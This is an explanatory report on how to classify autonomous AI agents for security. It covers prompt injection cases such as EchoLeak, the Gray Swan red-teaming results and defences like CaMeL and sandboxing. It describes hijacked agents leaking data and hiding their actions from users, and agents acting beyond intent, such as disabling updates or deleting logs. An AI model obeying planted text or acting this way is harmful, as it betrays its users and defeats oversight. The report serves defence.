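# Security categories for autonomous AI agents that act online

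## What is an AI agent that acts online, and what does it mean to classify one for security?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal over many steps. The tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment card. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchasing, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. Much of this happens on networks that security teams already protect with methods developed for laptops, servers, ordinary programs and human staff. An agent resembles each of these in some respects. Classifying an agent for security means deciding which existing rules apply to it, or whether it needs rules of its own.

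There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, defined one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. NIST limited its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions about air fares but includes one that buys the ticket. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, uses more practical criteria. An agent must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general request without step-by-step directions, have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools.

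### The agent loop

A user asks an agent that books travel through a browser to find and book a flight from Toronto to Lisbon on 12 March for under $700. This request is the agent's goal. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as opening an airline's search page. The model has no internet connection of its own, so the harness reads the tool call and makes the browser carry it out.

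When the page loads, the harness adds the result, either the page's text or a screenshot, to the model's input. That input now contains the goal, the first action and the page, and the model uses it to produce the next step, perhaps filling in the dates. The cycle repeats for the list of flights, the passenger form and the payment page. It stops when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, when the harness reaches a limit, or when a step needs the user's approval.

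*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces the cycle to gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome, and uses it to distinguish agents from workflows. A conventional booking script also opens pages and fills in forms, but in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so if the airline's site is down, it may try a reseller, and if the reseller requires an account, it may create one. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every site and action that a booking will involve.

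Every tool call passes through the harness, so an operator can use the harness to block an action, log it or hold it for approval. The model's input is harder to guard because the text of a web page arrives in the same stream as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's.

### How many agents are in use, and how much they do alone

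The travel agent could ask for approval at each page or complete the purchase without stopping, and the model might be identical in both cases. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests, and adds that most agents are not fully autonomous. The AI Agent Index website puts browser agents at levels 4 to 5 on an autonomy scale that ends at 5, with little chance for the user to intervene midway, and chat agents at levels 1 to 3. These levels can't be compared across scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a different scale and places the agents it studied at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, even though they sent email and ran commands on their own.

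The best recent figures on the spread of agents among companies come from McKinsey's annual global survey, published in August as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Forty percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. People who answer a consultancy's survey are probably keener on AI than most. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which uses a nationally representative survey, found that only 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

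Large companies report giving their AI systems considerable freedom. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million. For conversational AI and virtual agents, 59% said their teams' systems either act on their own within set rules, without routine checks, or complete a process without a person signing off. This figure measures what managers believe their own teams are running. There are also signs that companies are becoming more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the share of organisations that let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year. Among those that deploy autonomous agents, it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A different mix of respondents may explain part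 of such a large change in one month.

Measurements of actual use show less autonomy, though the data are older. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. In ten steps, the travel agent might barely reach the payment page. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

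Those last figures are less reassuring than they seem, because a model made the judgments, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and human involvement dropped from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Experienced users also supervise less, or at least differently. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, although experienced users also interrupted it more often. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few companies resemble Anthropic, but people who cannot read all of their agents' output cannot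 meaningfully approve each step.

### The parts of an agent and the terms for protecting them

A security team needs to look at an agent in pieces, because each piece fails differently and a different person may control it.

| Part | In the travel agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that picks each step | It misreads a fare rule or takes a shortcut its user would have refused |
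| Instructions | The developer's standing rules and the user's request | The rules leave a gap, or outside text overrides them |
| Tools | The browser, perhaps email and a calendar | A tool reaches further than the task requires |
| Memory | Saved preferences and notes from earlier trips | False information persists and distorts later bookings |
| Machine | The laptop or server on which the browser runs | The agent reaches files and networks that have nothing to do with travel |
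| Accounts | The airline login, the mailbox, the saved card | Whoever steers the agent can spend the money |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, use a shorter list of components: perception, reasoning, memory and action. They warn against studying these in isolation because they think the most dangerous failures often arise from interactions between components, as when a bad item in memory leads to a bad plan. Their list omits the machine and the accounts, but these belong in a security inventory because they are the parts a security team can most easily change. The team can move the browser to another machine or cancel a card, but it can rarely retrain a model.

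The machine an agent runs on is an endpoint, a device such as a laptop, phone or server that connects to a network and that a security team protects and monitors as a unit. Cloudflare's *What is an endpoint?* defines the term more loosely, as any device that connects to a computer network. The agent is not an endpoint under either definition because it is software. It may run on its user's laptop today and on a rented server tomorrow, while acting through the same airline account.

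A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit which files, machines and networks a program can reach. According to NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox*, an application in a sandbox usually has no free access to the file system or the network. An AI agent that books travel online needs the network to do its job, so any sandbox it works in must allow some network access.

Dummy data is a set of invented records, accounts or targets that an agent receives in place of real ones, such as a made-up passenger with a test card number. A live credential is a password, key, token or logged-in session that works on a real service. Replacing the test card with a real one means the agent's mistakes can cost money, even though the model and browser stay the same.

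Least privilege means giving a system only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The definitions under NIST's *least privilege* concern the amount of access. The time limit also matters, because a booking takes minutes and a stored login may last for months. For the travel agent, least privilege might mean a single-use card number with a $700 limit instead of the user's bank login. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the opposite example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

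A threat model sets out what needs protection, from whom, how harm could occur, and what is assumed to be true. NIST's *threat modeling* describes the exercise as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. A simple threat model for the travel agent would list the card and passport details as what needs protection, dishonest website operators as the adversary, and page text as the route of attack. It would also assume that the airline's own site is honest. That assumption may not be enough, because an agent that chooses its own sites can leave the airline's within a few steps.

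### What a classification decides

A threat category is a class of systems or dangers that a security team treats alike because the same controls, detection methods and responsible people apply. Classifying an agent therefore determines which controls it gets, who is responsible for it and what behavior counts as abnormal.

Suppose a company classifies the travel agent as browser software on an employee's laptop. The IT department updates it, the malware scanner covers it, and an alert fires if an unknown program starts. If the company instead classifies the agent as an account with spending rights, the finance department sets a limit, somebody reviews the permissions every quarter, and an alert fires on a purchase outside company policy. Both descriptions are accurate, but under the laptop rules alone a $4,000 booking would raise no alarm, because nothing unusual happened on the laptop.

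Deciding what counts as abnormal is probably the hardest part. Forty page loads in a minute at 3 a.m. would suggest that a person's account had been stolen, but may be routine for an agent. Missing a real intrusion is worse than raising a false alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an intruder acts under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents, and that systems refuse any agent missing from it. Before a company can do any of this, it has to recognise agents as a category of things to register.

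The agencies also want organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk. This may not be obvious for the travel agent, because one firm may supply the model and another the browser product, while the account belongs to the user or the user's employer. According to the AI Agent Index, individual developers often control only some of the inputs and processes, which makes it less clear who is accountable. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

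A new security category for agents is one possible remedy, but an existing one may be enough. A new category is worth adding only if it changes which controls apply to agents, who is responsible for them, or which alerts they trigger.

### Asset, route and source of harm

An agent can have three roles in a threat model, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of each. It can be an asset to protect, because an agent system gathers user information, company data and the keys to other services in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves. It can be an attacker's route to something else, as when an intruder compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. It can also be a source of harm itself, as an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to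 avoid reboots.

The procurement agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Nobody tricked the uptime agent. It had permission to change the settings, and the change served the goal as its operators had worded it.

Defences for one role may do nothing for another. Encrypting the travel agent's stored airline password protects the agent as an asset, but does not stop a hostile page from steering the agent after it has logged in. Even a perfect filter for hostile pages would not stop the agent from meeting the $700 limit by choosing a ticket with an overnight layover in a country the traveller has no visa for. In that case, the "from whom" of the threat model is not an outsider, which makes the method harder to apply because it usually starts by naming an adversary.

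NIST makes a similar distinction among the risks it considers new to agents. Some come from adversaries who feed the model hostile data or plant a backdoor in it. Others come from uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. NIST's request left out cases where a user deliberately uses an agent to attack someone else's systems. The agent is also a source of harm in these cases, but its user intends the damage.

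Most deployed agents fill more than one of these roles. Web content is the easiest route for outsiders to exploit, because anyone who can publish a web page can put text in front of a browsing agent.

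## How can web content take control of an agent?

Web content can take control of an agent through prompt injection because the model receives the web page and the user's request in the same stream of text. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the hostile instructions are in a page, email or file that the agent opens. US government testers call this agent hijacking.

### No firm boundary between instructions and data

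A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special markers show where the developer's rules end and where the user's message or a web page begins. Training teaches the model to give some of these parts more authority than others, and recent models usually follow this ranking. But because the ranking is only learned, nothing guarantees that text on a web page won't change the model's next action for the worse. Blocking web pages entirely would make the agent useless for tasks such as choosing a flight, which require it to read the fares.

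The software around the model often does little to separate trusted text from untrusted text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. An operating system, by contrast, separates the memory of different programs so that one cannot rewrite another. The agents also keep some of their security guidance in text files that the model reads in the same context, so text that arrives later can override it.

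An agent cannot use grammar to tell legitimate instructions in web content from malicious ones. An airline's page may tell passengers to enter their names as they appear in their passports, and an agent that books travel should comply. A hotel review that tells the agent to email those passports to a "verification desk" has the same grammatical form. The two requests differ in whether their source has the authority to make them, but an attacker can fake any sign of authority that consists of text.

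### From planted text to unauthorised action

Suppose the travel agent from the earlier example is comparing fares on a reseller's site that publishes customer reviews, and a thief has posted a review containing instructions for the agent. The thief did not have to break into the site to do this. Anthropic's account of browser defences counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier of malicious instructions.

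The agent opens the page, and the harness adds the review to the model's input along with the fares. This does no harm by itself. But if the model follows the planted text, its next tool call will do what the thief wants, perhaps emailing the user's passport scan to an outside address. The harness runs the call because the agent has permission to use email, and the mail service accepts it because the login is valid. The agent, now a confused deputy, then goes back to the fares and reports that it has booked the flight.

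This attack fails if the review never reaches the model, the model ignores it, the agent has no mailbox, or a control blocks mail to unknown addresses. Most published success rates measure only whether the model ignores the text.

An attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

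### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. It works on websites that build database commands by pasting in a visitor's input. A visitor who types a fragment of a command into the surname field can make the database run it, and so read or delete other people's records.

The standard fix is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with empty slots, and the database parses the command before the visitor's words are inserted. It therefore treats anything entered in the surname field as a surname.

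This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can fix the meaning of a command before it receives any data. It can also store a surname without interpreting it. A language model has no separate stage that fixes the meaning of the user's request, and no slot whose contents it is certain not to interpret. It has to interpret the page to do its task. Filtering out suspicious characters, an older and weaker defence against SQL injection, works even less well here because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly, translate it or put it in an image.

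Developers can therefore make a model less likely to follow planted text, but they cannot prove that it never will. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The idea behind the parameterised query can still work in the program that surrounds the model, and some of the strongest defences use it there.

### Attacks on deployed products

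The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email alongside confidential files and follow its instructions. Company data then left the company as part of a web address that the employee's software contacted automatically.

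Several boundaries failed in a row. A filter for hostile prompts let the email through, a rule against outside links missed one, and the outbound network control allowed the connection because it ran through a trusted Microsoft service. Displaying an answer was enough to move the data, so Copilot did not need the ability to send email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

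More capable agents give attackers more capabilities to exploit. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by having it summarise a website. Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed. If so, users need protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as a sandbox or tighter permissions.

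### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed public measurement of how often indirect prompt injections succeed comes from a three-week competition in late 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a part of NIST) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same result in rounder numbers, with more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people.

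The organisers built 41 scenarios. In each, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email or fixing a bug, and the attacker controlled one piece of what the agent would read. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they won only if the agent took that action and then gave its user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the concealment.

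Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions were hijacked more often (4.8%) than agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

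Despite the 0.5% rate, participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37.

These rates are hard to translate into real-world risk because the design biased them in both directions. Real attackers rarely see an agent's conversation, and the organisers asked companies to switch off the extra filters that normally surround their models, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. But the concealment rule lowered the rates by excluding harmful actions that the agent did not hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. The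 excluded actions still matter because telling the user afterwards does not undo the harm if, for example, the agent has already emailed their passport to a stranger.

The organisers also tried some of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attackers can apparently develop an attack against the most resistant model and reuse it against most other models.

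### Success rates in 2026

Newer models do much better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that in late 2025, an automated attacker that adapted its approach and combined several known techniques succeeded against browser agents 1% of the time. The Decoder reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios is not a large sample. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty, and attackers don't pick their scenarios at random.

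An agent's setting can affect its vulnerability to attack as much as its model does. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

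Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to its competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0%, and 4.1% for tasks on a graphical screen. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, but with misuse filters that passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Attacks had about the same low success rate against both models. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

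A benchmark of stored attacks tends to understate a new model's vulnerability, because the attacks weren't written for that model. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after the addition of nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer attacks probably account for much of the difference. NIST saw a larger increase in January 2025, when attacks designed for the agent under test raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. That agent is long obsolete, but the reason for distrusting old attacks still applies.

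Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both kinds of test. Reflection first tried one fixed message on 11 models with freely downloadable weights. On its main test, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling 1T, and was 3.1% for Reflection's own model, Beam. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and learn from them. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but the system could find a working attack in most scenarios.

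Such adaptive tests are not yet the norm. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, analysed 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials. They found that defences had received limited testing against attackers who adapt, and that the studies measured success in too many different ways to compare easily.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

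A low success rate offers less protection to an agent that meets many attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to hijack an agent independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. Making a model ten times harder to hijack therefore means that its users can encounter roughly ten times as many attacks before they face the same risk.

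In this formula, n is the number of hostile texts the agent reads. Most web pages contain none, so an agent that opens 30 pages to book a flight may never read one. An agent that sorts a company's public inbox could read many in a week, because anyone can send messages to that inbox.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
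|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, same benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's agreement for Fable 5.1 may be luck, since the rate there is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. The formula overpredicts in the other rows and is least accurate where there are the most attempts.

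The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts at every scenario, the attacker has broken only 1% of them, while the formula gives 63%. The formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts whenever success rates differ between scenarios in this way.

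Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. They see what failed and change it, so their hundredth attempt may be much stronger than their first.

Copies of the same agent tend to share the same weaknesses. If a thousand copies read the same hostile email and p is 1%, the expected number of hijacked agents is ten. But the actual number is more likely to be close to zero or in the hundreds, depending on whether the email works on that model. A company that runs one model everywhere should worry more about a mass hijacking than the average suggests.

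### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The easiest defence is to warn the model in its instructions. Reflection gave its agent a short policy to treat retrieved content as data and only the user's request as a source of intent. This cut the fixed message's success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T, and from 32.5% to 5.2% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On a second set of tasks, the attack still succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 11.6% of the time. Most models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But the policy is in the same stream of text as the retrieved content, and Reflection did not claim that it would stop attackers who adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

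Developers also use other models to protect the agent. In many of its products, Anthropic scans tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and Claude Code's default mode adds a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both independently. The two layers check different things, but an attack that disguises a harmful action as a natural part of the task might weaken both at once. The competition's scenarios used harmful actions of this kind.

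Design defences limit the damage an agent can do when the model follows planted text, on the assumption that it sometimes will. The simplest method is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. For example, a travel-booking agent without email access cannot email a user's passport to an attacker. Two well-known rules of thumb, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two, identify kinds of access that are dangerous to combine.

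Limits like these have to be enforced outside the model. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, which an operating system would avoid. They concluded that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, although some of the agents' features remain insecure by design.

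CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further and applies the idea behind parameterised queries. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads the web pages but cannot call tools, and can only return values such as a price or a departure time. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a policy, such as one that allows passport details to go only to the airline. A hostile review cannot add a step that sends an email, because the program's steps were set before either model read the review.

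On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That drop is modest, but it would probably be larger for browsing the open web. If the airline's site is down, a program written in advance can switch to a reseller only if it already includes that option, and it cannot specify in advance where to click on a page with an unfamiliar layout. Somebody also has to write the policies. If these are too strict, the user will face constant requests for approval and may start granting them without reading.

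CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes and where data may flow, but even a perfect policy cannot ensure that the content of a page is true. For example, a dishonest reseller can still describe a flight with two overnight stops as direct. The second model would pass that description on, and the program would buy the ticket with the right card, from a permitted seller and for less than $700.

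## Do agents need a threat category separate from conventional endpoints?

Agents need a separate threat category for some purposes, but not for protecting the machines they run on, where the rules for laptops and servers still apply. Those rules cover much less of what an agent does through online accounts, and they hardly address harm that no user ordered and no attacker caused.

### What endpoint protection assumes

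Endpoint protection began as antivirus software, which compared files with a list of known malicious ones. Current products also record which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and raise an alert when the pattern resembles an attack. This approach depends on four assumptions: software can tell malicious code from benign code, each device has one accountable user, normal behaviour is stable, and a compromise leaves traces on the machine. None of these was ever completely true, since people share computers and some malware exists only in memory, but they hold often enough for the approach to be useful.

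Suppose the travel agent runs in a browser on an employee's laptop, where the employee is already logged in to company email, an airline and the expenses system. A hijacked agent and a working one are the same program. The browser is genuine, its files match the vendor's, and the harness carries out the same kinds of tool call in both cases. The only difference is a few sentences in an online hotel review, which a malware scanner would not normally flag. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in a comment to NIST that prompt injection requires no access to the government systems it targets.

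Add-ons make malicious code harder to recognise. Personal agents such as OpenClaw accept "skills", which are mainly written instructions for doing a task. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task, so a scanner cannot predict from the skill what the agent will do with it. But skills can also include ordinary programs, and they cite a report from the scanning service VirusTotal that documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. The first assumption therefore still holds for any code that an agent downloads and runs, but not for the text it reads.

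The assumption of one accountable user fails more completely. The airline's and the laptop's records both show the employee's account, although the model chose each step and a stranger's web page may have influenced those choices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches on company devices. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, regardless of the requester's permissions. If the records show only the agent's account, an investigator cannot tell from them who made the request.

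Agents that serve several people may also reveal one user's secrets to another. In their main tests, Pirch and colleagues got all four of the agents they studied to do this. A company can restore accountability by naming an owner for each agent and recording whose request it is carrying out, but the device doesn't supply this information by itself.

Some agents behave more predictably than others. The travel agent may visit two sites on Monday and forty on Tuesday because the first two had sold out, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. Agents with narrow jobs are easier to monitor. If an agent can call only a fare-search tool and one airline's booking tool, it has fewer possible actions than any employee, and an attempt to do anything else is a clear warning. A company can make an agent's behaviour more predictable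 by restricting its tools, but restricting a general browser agent in this way would remove much of the reason for using it.

Whether a compromise leaves traces on the machine depends on where the agent acts. Ordinary monitoring works well when an agent runs commands locally. Pirch and colleagues monitored their agents with eBPF, a Linux feature that can report events such as file changes and network connections. Once they set it to follow every process an agent started, it also captured the activity of sub-agents and tools in isolated containers.

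A browser agent that emails a passport scan to a thief leaves much less evidence on the laptop. The laptop records an encrypted connection to the company's usual mail service, as it does all day. The email is on the mail provider's server, and the review that caused it may survive only in the harness's record of the model's input. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, company data also left through a trusted service without any malware on the employee's machine. A security team can still investigate such a case, but it has to collect evidence from the harness and online services, and keep that evidence out of the agent's reach. Pirch and colleagues' attempt to tamper with log files succeeded against three of the four agents.

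### What NIST considers new about agents

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST separated the risks that agents share with other software from those that come from an agent's model. It set aside the shared risks, such as flaws in how a system checks logins or manages its memory, and asked about hostile data, planted backdoors and uncompromised models that threaten security by their own behaviour.

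Some of the defences NIST listed are established practices, such as least privilege and zero-trust design, in which a system checks every request wherever in the network it comes from. Others are specific to AI, such as instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. NIST also asked whether any existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 930 organisations and individuals replied to NIST's request for information on security considerations for AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count over 80 substantive comments. In NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity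 remain relevant but need adapting.

This agreement doesn't settle how to classify agents. A company could accept both statements and still manage its agents as workloads, identities, insiders or a category of their own. Each approach has supporters among the commenters or elsewhere in the security industry.

### When a separate category is justified

A separate category is justified if agents need different controls, detection methods or responsible people than an existing category provides. A security team can test this by applying an existing category's rules unchanged to an agent and looking for what they don't cover. If one more checklist item would close the gap, the existing category is probably good enough.

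Standards bodies call a set of such additions an overlay or a profile. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position among commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should add overlays for agents to its existing frameworks instead of building a parallel framework.

There are good reasons to add threat categories sparingly. Each one needs an inventory, an owner and staff who understand its alerts. An incident can also go unhandled if two teams each think the other is responsible for it.

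### Agents as workloads that need familiar controls

Some people see agents as workloads, which are programs or services that an IT department runs and manages as a unit, usually on a server. They expect established controls to be mostly sufficient. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports, for example, that the Cybersecurity Coalition regards agents as an evolution of existing technology and not a new paradigm. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, told NIST that it sees agents with far too much access and too little containment. Its recommendations include restricted environments, file access limited to specific folders and short-lived credentials, all of which would suit any program on a server.

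Pirch and colleagues make the most detailed case for familiar controls. They compare the language model to the user of an operating system and the harness to the kernel, which controls access to files and other resources. The agent's tools correspond to the requests that a user's programs make to the kernel. An operating system should remain secure even when a user is dishonest or falls for a phishing email, because the kernel blocks any action the user lacks permission for. If harnesses worked the same way, nobody would have to prove that a model can resist every planted instruction.

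The tests support this argument. Each of the four agents faced 16 attacks, with up to three attempts per attack, and all ran on the same language model.

| Agent | Successful attacks, out of those that applied | Successful attacks on things a sandbox should protect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
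| Nanobot, with its optional sandbox on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| IronClaw, designed for security | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |

Since the model was the same, the differences must come mostly from the software around it. NemoClaw is OpenClaw with controls added from outside, and those controls stopped four of the five attacks in the last column. All four agents sent unsolicited messages to strangers when the attacker asked, and none had a control against this.

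The comparison with operating systems has limits. Processors can mark an area of memory as data and block the execution of anything in it, but language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Operating systems also let users make harmful mistakes with their own files. Similarly, an agent allowed to read a passport scan and send email can email the scan to a thief without exceeding its permissions, unless someone has also restricted where the scan may be sent.

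In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the fundamentals the industry has relied on for three decades still decide whether an organisation withstands an attack, because agents and human attackers use the same techniques and the same controls stop both. McKerchar was writing about the summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into real organisations. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed, the models exploited common weaknesses such as poor passwords and reused credentials.

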